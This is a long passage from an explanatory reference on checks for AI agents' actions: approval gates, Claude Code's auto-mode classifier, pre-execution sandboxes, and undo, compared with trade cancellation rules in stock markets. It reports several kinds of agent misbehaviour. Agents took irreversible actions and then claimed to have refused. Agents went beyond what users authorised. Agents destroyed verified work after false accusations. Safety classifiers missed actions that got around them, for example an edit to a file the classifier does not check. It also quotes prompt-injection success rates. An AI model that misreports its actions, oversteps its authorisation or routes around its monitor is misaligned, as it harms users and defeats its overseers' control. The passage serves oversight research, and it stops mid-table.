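They then tried three safeguards. The first was a written instruction to the agent not to delete, roll back or reverse verified work without new evidence that others could check. The second was a gate in the surrounding software that blocked those actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time. The third was the same gate, switched on only when the agent seemed to be accepting false blame or ignoring evidence. The results below combine the models GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, each running in four agent programs.

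| Safeguard | Mean harm | Over-correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 41.9% |
| Written instruction | 11.4 | 13.2% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 9.6 | 11.9% |
| Gate switched on by warning signs | 8.9 | 10.8% |

The gate on irreversible actions reduced mean harm by 72%. The written instruction did nearly as well on average but was less dependable. Across the eight combinations of model and program, mean harm ranged from about 3 to 30 with the instruction and from about 4 to 14 with the gate.

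Every accusation in the experiment was false, so a gate that blocked all corrections would have had a perfect score. Mao and colleagues did not measure how often their gate would delay a needed repair. They also use "irreversible" loosely, since a backup could reverse some of the rollbacks and deletions that the gate held. But the agents did the damage while trying to fix something, which shows that an agent allowed to undo work without asking can destroy good work whenever it believes a false report.

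### Who decides what is irreversible

All these schemes depend on classifying the action correctly, and the agent itself is a poor choice to do it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, found cases in which agents took irreversible actions and then claimed to have refused. AWS also advises against relying on any language model that has read the untrusted material the request was based on, because an attacker's text could cause it to mark a dangerous action as low-risk. AWS prefers fixed rules and allows a model's classification only as an extra input that the rules check.

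Someone still has to write the fixed rules. Toolmakers can label their own tools as read-only or destructive under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Waghmare and Sufi compared such labels with their own classifications for 481 tools and found that 118 differed. For 20 of the tools, the makers' labels would have let the agent act alone where Waghmare and Sufi's classifications required approval, and for 41 the makers' labels would have required approval where Waghmare and Sufi's did not.

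Waghmare and Sufi's classes are drafts that they prepared with help from AI. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and settled on a rating for 148, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Of these, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo, and six were lower. Because Sufi was the only reviewer and is also an author, the review can't establish how accurate the drafts are, but the differences do show how much the ratings depend on judgement. Some arose from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change or who could reverse it.

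The drafts and the review disagree most about when an agent may act without asking, which is the boundary that matters most for this position. The drafts put 31 of the reviewed tools in R1, the class of changes that an agent may make alone, and the review kept only one of them there. Counting R0 as well, the new ratings would require the agent to ask before using 36 tools that the drafts let it use alone, and would remove that requirement for only two. If the review is right, very few changes are safe to leave to the agent, and requiring approval only for irreversible actions comes close to requiring it for every change.

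### The cost of being strict when in doubt

Supporters can reply that an agent should ask whenever an action's class is unknown, and Waghmare and Sufi's software puts any action it doesn't recognise in R4. In the earlier example, asking about a reversible action wastes 80 cents ($8.80 instead of $8), while letting an irreversible one through loses $4. With a reliable reviewer, asking about unknown actions saves money if more than one in six of them are irreversible. But this calculation treats each request separately. If unnecessary requests make reviewers careless, they also weaken the check on irreversible actions.

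The drawback is greater still if the software refuses an action instead of asking for approval. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that looks for a way to undo each change before the agent makes it. The gate uses a hand-written table of which actions reverse or compensate for others. It scores the recovery path from 0 to 1 according to its weakest step, and refuses the action if the score is below 0.8 or if it finds no complete path. It can therefore refuse actions that someone could partly compensate for, as well as irreversible ones.

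Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on tau-squared-bench, where agents earn a score between 0 and 1 for completing tasks correctly. The average score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and type of task. In the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, perhaps because the gate stopped some of their mistaken bookings. The two strongest models scored lower with the gate in five of six comparisons. One of them, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in the shop tasks. These scores don't measure how much harm the gate prevented, so they can't show whether its benefits outweighed the lost performance.

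A gate that asked a person would probably lose less, because the person could approve legitimate changes. Kang and colleagues built a gate that searches the user's recent messages for a "yes" and asks for one if it finds none, but they report no comparative results for it. This search could mistake agreement to one thing for permission to do another.

A company can also make more actions reversible, as Railway did with its 48-hour window for deletions, instead of asking for approval more often. Waghmare and Sufi let a company move an action into R1 if software first saves the earlier state and confirms the save. If the save fails, the action keeps its stricter class. Saving a copy never lowers the class of a disclosure. They simulated this in the replay by saving private files before agents added to them, which removed only one of the 1,904 requests in harmless runs. Nearly all the others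 came from the customer-service runs, where agents were changing things like bookings and orders.

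## The case for automatic checks before every action

The third position is to have software check every action before it takes effect. This usually delays the agent by a few seconds at most. Stock exchanges use a similar check, with price bands that reject orders priced too far from the market. Supporters think human approval and later correction shouldn't be the only options. They argue that people approve dangerous actions too readily, and that some mistakes leave no sign that would prompt a correction.

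### What human reviewers catch

Claude Code's newer auto mode replaces the user's approval of each command with a classifier, a language model that labels each proposed action as allowed or blocked. By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human approval. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the classifier the same commands.

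| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Using the testers as well as the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943, because the testers blocked just six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

Testers also got worse over a session, a decline called approval fatigue. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But even early on, testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the result.

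Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. However, the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) suggests that this is partly because a plan gives the reviewer much more information than the usual prompt, which is a raw command on a single line. Users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of judgement.

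Some users stop reviewing altogether. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the command. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it means approving everything inside the script. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect less growing trust than habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. It suggests that prompts should tell users whether they could recover from the action.

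Anthropic's experiment is limited because the company was testing its own product and the testers had no code of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully.

Some evidence also suggests that people do better under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action blocked roughly 60% of this overreach, judging from the published figures, and an automatic reviewer blocked about 54%. The study is too small for that difference to mean much.

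Sixty per cent is still far above 13.6%. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, about everyday matters such as spending money or sending messages, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers faced a single bad command among many harmless ones, which is probably closer to what developers see at work. Fewer and clearer prompts might therefore improve human review, which would strengthen the case for asking only about irreversible actions.

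Yan also tested standing rules, in which participants decided in advance whether the system should allow each kind of action, forbid it or ask them first. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and, when asked, approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

### How the classifier decides

Auto mode sends only some actions to the classifier. According to Anthropic, the agent can read and search files without a check, and run commands that match narrow permissions set by the user. Edits to files inside the project also skip the classifier, because version control lets the user review and reverse them. The classifier checks everything else, including web requests and most shell commands (text instructions to the operating system).

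The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks each action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage reconsiders the action with step-by-step reasoning. Error rates that Anthropic published in March 2026 show that the second stage makes the classifier less obstructive but also less safe.

| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
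|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls wrongly blocked (10,000 tested) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed (52 tested) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data leaks missed (1,000 tested) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for instance by using a password it happened to find. The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday mistakes, but it comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

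The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the results of tool calls because they may contain an attacker's instructions. But this removes useful evidence too. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent chooses a job by its name, the classifier can't check whose job it is.

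According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier enforces a few rules whatever the user says, including a ban on sending private data outside. It waives other rules if the user has specifically requested the action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the branch's history, but "clean up the repo" does not. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

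In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic says it has found no fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It also acknowledges that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who carefully reviews every action.

### How well it holds up

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested this weakness with 128 requests whose goal was clear but whose scope was not, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" when similarly named jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions, or 81%.

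Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits, which the classifier doesn't check. Even if it blocked a command to cancel a colleague's job, the agent could remove the job by editing the file that listed it. This was unusually easy because the simulated systems kept such files inside the project. Of the actions it did check, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

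Ji and colleagues say that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the requests to be difficult. They also tested auto mode as it was in April 2026. Anthropic later strengthened the classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents with malicious instructions planted in material they read. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attacks succeeded when it had full access and 5.8% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions, so the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have succeeded. None of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without it, so auto mode accounts for little of that result.

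Anthropic examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

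These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety system flags. If it flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode share falls even if that mode is no safer. Users also chose their own mode, and those doing the riskiest work may have stayed with manual approval because Anthropic had said in March that auto mode was no replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it can't separate that effect from differences in users and their work.

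### Mistakes that raise no error

Althoubi's *Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls an action a silent failure if it takes effect wrongly without raising an error. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but someone adds a line near the top before the edit arrives. The agent then overwrites the wrong lines and reports success.

Althoubi argues that later checks are badly suited to such mistakes. A rollback triggered by an error report never starts, because the system doesn't report an error. An automated test passes if it doesn't cover the damaged part of the file, and people can't inspect everything that a fast agent does. Althoubi proposes that the software refuse any action it can't match to a definite target. A refusal wastes one of the agent's steps, but it alerts the agent that something is wrong.

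To measure silent failures, Althoubi specified the correct result of each action before carrying it out. Each trial then counted as a success, a silent failure or a clean failure, in which the action doesn't take effect and the agent learns of it. One set of trials used 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi shifted lines or changed indentation to imitate a file changing after the agent has read it.

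Edits that identified their target by line number failed silently 99.1% of the time after the code shifted by one line. Edits that named a function modified the wrong one in 12.7% of cases even when the file hadn't changed, because two functions shared a name. Edits that quoted the code they were meant to replace never failed silently, provided the software required an exact match and refused ambiguous ones.

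Althoubi then built a checker that accepts near matches only when one candidate is clearly better than the rest. It allowed one silent failure in 8,320 trials. But it completed only 51% of single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for a more permissive method that failed silently 2.3% of the time. The better choice depends on whether someone is likely to catch the permissive method's mistakes later.

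The other half of the study tested 9,930 shell commands, four-fifths of them deliberately invalid. The checker tested whether each command was well formed, whether the program existed and whether its help text listed the requested options. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones, or 7% once Althoubi set it to ignore one ambiguous type of option. It typically took under three milliseconds and didn't use a language model.

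This is weaker evidence about silent failures. The first two tests caught half of the invalid commands without a false alarm, but a computer normally reports an error when a command is malformed or its program doesn't exist. Invalid commands are also likely to be much rarer in practice. All 42 commands that Althoubi collected from a Claude model were valid. If one command in a hundred were invalid, about seven in eight of the checker's warnings would be false, so Althoubi recommends that the checker warn about doubtful options but not block the command.

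The method assumes an agent that makes mistakes but isn't trying to get around the check. It also tests only whether an action is valid and unambiguous, so a correctly written command to delete the wrong customer's records would pass.

### Running a command before approving it

Software may need more than a command's text to judge whether the command is harmful. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which normally deletes files that the computer can regenerate. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, and in one of the paper's examples the command also deletes the source code and its history.

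The Caper system saves the state of an isolated copy of the workspace and runs the agent's command there with the network switched off. A language model then compares a short report of the effects with what the user asked for. If the model approves the result, Caper keeps it. Otherwise Caper restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 682 tasks from SABER, a set of coding requests with specific dangers. They also built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites files, and paired each with a task whose tool is harmless.

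| Safeguard | Harm in SABER tasks | Harm in hidden-damage tasks | Harmless pairs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Agent sees its changes and can undo them | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper in place of auto mode's classifier | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The researchers used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so the figures are more a test of Anthropic's design than of the product it sells. They still show how much a check can miss when it reads only the command. Asking a model to predict the command's effects from the project's files reduced harm in the hidden-damage tasks to 3.9%, but also blocked 61.8% of the harmless pairs. Running the command removed most of the uncertainty about its effects.

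Caper typically took 3.2 seconds to approve a command, plus about half a second for the trial run. That is quicker than most people, but checking 200 commands would take about twelve minutes. Caper checks only shell commands, and malicious code could run harmlessly during the trial and do its damage later.

An agent could also divide a harmful change into steps that each look innocent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found that human reviewers facing this problem approved fewer unsafe actions when a display explained what the next step would complete than when they saw the same evidence in an ordinary log. The sample was too small to establish the size of the difference.

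### Why checks still need undo

People who favour correction can accept most of this evidence and still argue that systems need undo for the errors that checks miss. Auto mode already depends on undo for edits inside a project, and Caper can run commands before approving them only because it can restore the earlier state. Althoubi also regards checks, rollback and later review as complementary.

The cost model at the start of this reference shows how much correcting mistakes afterwards could save, even with an automatic check in place. If a check costs one cent per action and catches 83% of wrong actions, each of which does $900 of harm, and the other values stay the same, the expected cost per action is $1.54 with the check alone and 29 cents with both the check and later correction. The second figure assumes that people find the mistakes the check misses as often as any others. That is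 doubtful because some failures are silent, and how long real mistakes go unnoticed varies widely.

The results for agents that could undo their own changes also support the reply, despite the high rate of harm, because undo nearly always worked when the agent used it. In the hidden-damage tasks, only three of the 66 runs in which the agent undid something ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it never used undo. In the SABER tasks, undo gave no overall benefit, which Wu and colleagues attribute to credentials that the agent had already sent and could not recall.

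Undo can't help with an irreversible action that gets past the check. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes infrastructure changes, and its documentation shows how to require a person's approval for chosen commands while auto mode handles the rest. But the sample rule for `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository, covers only commands that begin with those two words. If the agent writes the command another way, nobody is asked to approve the upload. So even a user who wants to approve only a few dangerous actions needs software that can recognise them in every form.

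## What cancelled trades show

Trading programs in US stock markets buy and sell in fractions of a second, too fast for people to approve each trade. Officials have long corrected the programs' mistakes afterwards by cancelling trades made at absurd prices. Since 2010, however, exchanges and regulators have relied less on cancelling bad trades and more on preventing them.

### How an official cancels a trade

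Each exchange cancels trades made on its own market. FINRA, the private body that oversees US brokers, handles trades that brokers make elsewhere in the same shares. FINRA (2010) defined a trade as "clearly erroneous" if it contains an obvious error in any of its terms, such as the price, the number of shares or the identity of the security. For shares listed on an exchange, officials mostly judge whether a trade is clearly erroneous by its price.

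When an exchange cancels a trade, one of the parties has usually requested it. According to Nasdaq's *Clearly Erroneous Filing*, a member firm must submit a written complaint within 30 minutes of the trade. Nasdaq generally decides within another 30 minutes, and always before regular trading opens at 9:30 a.m. on the next trading day. A senior official can also start a review without a complaint.

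Under FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a FINRA officer normally starts the review and generally acts within 30 minutes of learning of the trade. A broker can request a review only if a fault in its own systems caused a trade outside the official price limits, and it must certify that the fault was genuine.

The official compares the trade with a reference price, which is normally the price at which that share last sold on any US market. The table gives the smallest difference that counts as an error.

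| Reference price or event | Regular hours, for securities without price bands | Before and after regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a share last sold for $40, and at 7 p.m. a broker's program mistakenly sells 1,000 shares at $35.50. That is 11.25% below the reference price, so Nasdaq would cancel the sale if the broker complained by 7:30. A sale at $36.50, only 8.75% below, would normally stand and cost the broker $3,500, even if everyone agreed it was a mistake. If the program had made the same error in 20 or more securities within five minutes, only sales at $28 or less would qualify for cancellation.

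The threshold for cancelling trades is highest for the largest errors, partly because so many other traders need to know quickly whether their trades will stand. For these errors, officials can also use an earlier reference price, since the last sale may itself be part of the error. For a single extreme price, Nasdaq can accept a complaint up to an hour after the trade.

Cancelling a trade is a form of restoration because it returns the buyer's money and the seller's shares. Until 2010, FINRA could also change a trade's terms, but now it can only void the trade. MIAX's *Clearly Erroneous Error Review or Appeal* (2023), a form for the exchange's members, still lets a firm request a different price.

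A party that loses from a cancellation can generally appeal within 30 minutes of hearing about it. FINRA's committee usually rules on the same trading day. But nobody can appeal FINRA's refusal to cancel a trade, or a ruling it makes jointly with an exchange. (The current rule is inconsistent about whether firms can appeal rulings on trades outside the price limits.)

These rules don't cover fraud. If a hacker trades from a customer's account, FINRA doesn't treat the trades as clearly erroneous. An attacker who takes over an AI agent can likewise make it take actions that look ordinary, so a test for obvious errors would miss many of them.

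### The crash of 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), described it in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000.

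After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel all trades at prices at least 60% away from the share's earlier price. So an investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got the share back, while one who had sold it for $17 did not.

Nobody could have worked out that cut-off in advance. A few months earlier, FINRA had announced thresholds for regular hours of 3% to 10%, depending on the price, with 10% for errors involving five or more securities. Officials could depart from these figures in unusual conditions, and after the event they did.

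The joint report suggests that this uncertainty made the crash worse. Market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell shares, had to consider that officials might cancel only some of their trades. Suppose a firm bought a $40 share for $15 during the crash and sold it for $30 a few minutes later. Under the 60% rule, officials would cancel the purchase but let the sale stand. The firm would then owe a share it no longer had. If it had to pay $40 for a replacement, its $15 profit would become a $10 loss.

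Many market makers reduced their trading or stopped, which left fewer buyers as prices fell. The report lists possible cancellations as one of several reasons, along with doubts about the accuracy of the price data and the firms' own limits on losses. It doesn't estimate how much each reason contributed, but many of the firms investigators interviewed complained that the cut-off was high and that officials weren't transparent about how they had set it.

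Correction can therefore harm people who have made no mistake, even before it happens. Customers who know that a company may later reverse what its agent agreed with them may hesitate to rely on the agreement. Clear limits on what the company can reverse, and for how long, reduce that problem.

Regulators responded with preventive measures and clearer rules for correction. Within weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*, the SEC had approved a trial of automatic pauses in the trading of individual stocks and published proposals to revise the cancellation rules. The revised rules, which took effect that September, set common standards for errors involving many securities and gave officials less discretion.

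### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

An error at Knight Capital, then a large US broker, tested those rules on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but the eighth still had an obsolete program. When trading opened, that program kept sending orders without registering that other traders had already filled them.

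While trying to handle 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, covering 154 stocks and 397 million shares. It lost over $460 million.

The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Because the error involved more than 20 securities, a trade had to be at least 30% away from the reference price to qualify for cancellation, and most of Knight's trades were much closer than that. The SEC found 37 stocks whose price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, but a 10% move was still well short of the threshold.

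Cancelling more trades would have helped Knight at the expense of the firms on the other side, which had traded in good faith. The rules protect the market from absurd prices but leave the cost of most mistakes with whoever made them. That gives brokers a reason to prevent errors, but it also means a firm can't rely on cancellation to reverse the losses its own software causes.

Knight's own attempt to roll back its software made things worse. Engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then began to run the obsolete program too.

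The SEC concluded that Knight lacked adequate automatic controls at the last point before orders left the firm. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main risk-monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades were made and depended on people to notice a problem. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. At the average rate it built them up, it would have reached the $2 million limit in about a second.

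Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

### The nickel trades of March 2022

A much larger event occurred at the London Metal Exchange (LME) on 8 March 2022, when the price of nickel more than doubled in a few hours and passed $100,000 a tonne. The exchange stopped trading that morning and cancelled all of the day's nickel trades, worth about $12 billion.

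The exchange cancelled these trades because it considered the market as a whole disorderly. Most of them were not mistakes under the US rules, since buyers and sellers had agreed to the prices. The exchange feared that letting the trades stand would require its members to provide almost $20 billion in additional security and force several into default. In effect, it returned the market to where it had been the previous day, which also undid the trades of people who had done nothing wrong.

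The sellers lost their profits when the London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled the trades. Elliott Associates, an investment fund, claimed about $456 million from the LME, and the trading firm Jane Street claimed about $15 million. The High Court in London rejected both claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal rejected Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The judges held that the LME's rules allowed it to cancel the trades, that it had done so lawfully, and that it did not have to consult the traders first.

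The rulings settled whether the LME could cancel the trades, but not whether it should have been able to avoid doing so. In March 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the exchange £9.2 million for inadequate preparation for severe market stress. The regulator found that relatively junior staff working overnight had suspended the exchange's price bands, the automatic limits meant to slow such a rise. Those limits might have contained the problem that the exchange then had to correct by hand, at great cost to some traders.

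### From cancelling trades to preventing them

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the rule Knight broke, in November 2010, before Knight's failure. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Before an order leaves the broker, software must reject it if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is out of line, or if it appears to be a duplicate. Surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after each trade. The rule combines an automatic pre-check with damage confinement, without requiring a person to approve orders.

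Price bands add a second check, run by the markets. Since 2013, they have set the lowest and highest prices at which each share can trade, based on its average price over the previous five minutes. A large company's share averaging $40 can normally trade within 5% of that price, from $38 to $42. If a program tried to sell that share for $35.50 at two in the afternoon, no exchange would carry out the sale at that price.

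Price bands and capital limits catch different mistakes. A price band would have done little to limit Knight's losses, because most of its orders were at acceptable prices and the problem was how many it sent. A capital limit catches that kind of error, but it lets through a small order at a ridiculous price.

For several years, the price bands and the cancellation rules were inconsistent. Some $40 shares had bands 10% from the reference price, while the threshold for cancelling a trade was 5%. A sale at $37 could therefore pass the automatic check and still be cancelled. Traders wanted to know that a trade inside the bands would stand.

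In 2022, FINRA and the exchanges largely gave them that assurance. FINRA argued, in the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2022), that bands could be considered superior to cancellation because they prevent bad trades "in the first instance", and that cancellation was therefore mostly unnecessary while the bands were operating. The SEC approved the change for one exchange on 1 September, and FINRA's version took effect a month later.

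Officials can still review a trade made in regular hours if one of a few exceptions applies:

- The bands don't cover the security, or they were unavailable at the time. Warrants, which give the holder a right to buy shares at a set price, are one kind of security without bands.
- A technical fault let a trade through outside the bands, or the trade took place after the share's main exchange had ordered a halt.
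- The bands were based on a wrong price, either because of an event such as a share split or because trading resumed after a pause without the usual auction.

The last exception shows how an automatic check can work as designed and still fail. In an example from the SEC notice, a company replaces every ten of its $5 shares with one new share, which should be worth about $50. By mistake, the new share opens at $5. The software sets the bands at $4.50 and $5.50, so it allows sales at $5 and would block a sale at $50. Officials can then use $50 as the reference price when deciding which trades to cancel. An automatic check on an agent has the same weakness if it relies on an out-of-date customer record or a wrong account balance.

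### Rules for trading overnight

Exchanges are now extending these protections to overnight trading. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca are expected to begin trading from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. on 6 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). Overnight trading, currently on other venues, makes up about 0.8% of US share trading by value, according to Gupta's *23×5 trading begins Dec 6*. With so few buyers and sellers, a single mistaken order can move a price a long way.

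The existing bands apply only in regular hours, so the exchanges and FINRA asked for a separate set. The SEC agreed in August, in its *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The night's limits will depend on two prices, the day's official closing price and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit will be 20% below the lower price, and the upper limit will be 20% above the higher one. If both prices are $40, the share can trade between $32 and $48 that night. If the last sale was at $42 instead, the upper limit rises to $50.40.

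These bands are cruder than the daytime ones because they don't move with the market, and reaching one doesn't automatically pause trading. During the day, a share's main exchange must pause trading if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, and trading usually restarts with an auction. The exchanges expect too few traders at night for a useful auction. The main exchange can instead halt a share for the rest of the night.

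In Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), the exchanges and FINRA acknowledge that price bands can block genuine price changes as well as errors. Using trading data from Blue Ocean, an existing overnight venue, they estimated that the bands would affect about one security a night on average, with less than 0.1% of the volume. Blue Ocean already rejects orders more than 20% away from its own reference price, so they counted trades near that limit instead of rejected orders. They plan to collect better data and, in 2027, to propose bands that move with the market.

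In a plan published in the Federal Register, Nasdaq told the SEC that its protections against clearly erroneous trades, including cancellation, would not change at night. Its night session will accept only orders that name a price, and will reject any priced too far beyond the best current offer or bid, which for a $40 share means more than $4. NYSE Arca is also adapting its cancellation rules and pre-trade risk checks, according to FindKnowDo's *NYSE Arca Files Plan for 23/5 Overnight Trading*.

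The wide overnight bands again allow trades that can later be cancelled. FINRA can cancel an off-exchange trade outside regular hours if its price is at least 10% away from a reference price of $40. A sale at $35 would be inside the overnight band, but FINRA could still cancel it. When an automatic check allows errors this large, more is left to correct afterwards.

The market precedent therefore supports combining correction with automatic prevention, but only weakly supports correction alone. Exchanges could already cancel trades in 2010 and still found it necessary to add checks before execution. When those checks became good enough, the exchanges gave up much of their power to cancel, keeping the rest for cases in which a check was missing, faulty or based on wrong information. None of these reforms required people to approve individual trades.

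### What an agent would need

Cancellation works in stock markets because of four conditions that AI agents often lack. The first is a shared record. US markets report their trades to a common feed called the consolidated tape, so officials can see what happened, when and at what price. Corrections go into the same record. Under a Nasdaq proposal in the Federal Register (2009), a cancelled trade would be removed from the tape only once the ruling could no longer be appealed.

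An agent that books a flight, emails a client and updates a database leaves a separate record with each service. The agent's own log may list every tool call, but it won't show whether the client forwarded the email or a colleague used the new database entry. The airline doesn't have to accept the log as proof of what happened.

Cancellation also requires someone with authority over both parties. Brokers accept an exchange's rules when they join it, including its power to cancel trades they would rather keep. FINRA generally follows the exchanges' decisions on related trades, so the same error should get the same treatment wherever it happened. A company has comparable authority over its own files and employees, and Railway could restore its customer's database because it controlled the servers. But nobody can order the airline, the client and the database owner all to reverse their part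 of one agent's mistake. Payment systems come closer to having such an authority, although each system sets its own rule for when a payment becomes final.

The third condition is a short, known window for reversal. Thirty minutes is enough for brokers because they watch prices closely and an absurd price is easy to spot. An agent's mistake may take days to surface. A longer window gives the agent's owner more time to find the mistake, but it makes other people wait longer before they can safely rely on what the agent did. Services also set different windows, so if a task involves several services, the owner may be able to reverse only some of the steps once someone notices a problem.

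Finally, the exchanges' test is simple. It compares two numbers, so two officials who look at the same trade will usually reach the same answer. Some agent actions allow a similar test. Software can compare an invoice with the agreed price, or detect that an agent has deleted 4,000 records when the user expected about 40. But comparing numbers won't reveal that an email went to the wrong person or that a contract contains a bad clause. A classifier can assess such cases, though less predictably. Even in markets, the price test is deliberately narrow and leaves many real mistakes uncorrected, such as the sale at $36.50.

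An agent that works inside one company's systems, for example on a software team's code, can come close to meeting all four conditions. One that works across many outside services usually has only its own log and whatever undo period each service offers.

Automatic limits are easier to copy, since they don't need anyone else's agreement. Knight could have enforced its $2 million limit without asking any exchange or trader. An agent's owner can likewise cap how much it spends in an hour, how many records it deletes or how many messages it sends, and block requests that look like duplicates. A cap on messages would stop an agent from sending ten thousand wrong emails before anyone looked.

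## What reversed payments show

Banks can reverse payments, but some payment methods make this easier than others. Suppose a company's agent pays the same $5,000 invoice twice. If the agent used a company card, the company can dispute the second charge and will probably get the money back. If it used cryptocurrency, the company can only ask the supplier for a refund.

The table compares five kinds of payment under the usual US rules and omits many exceptions. An automated clearing house (ACH) debit is a payment that the payee collects from the payer's bank account, as utilities do with monthly bills. FedNow is the Federal Reserve's instant payment service.

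| Payment | Who can reverse it | Time limit | Grounds | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
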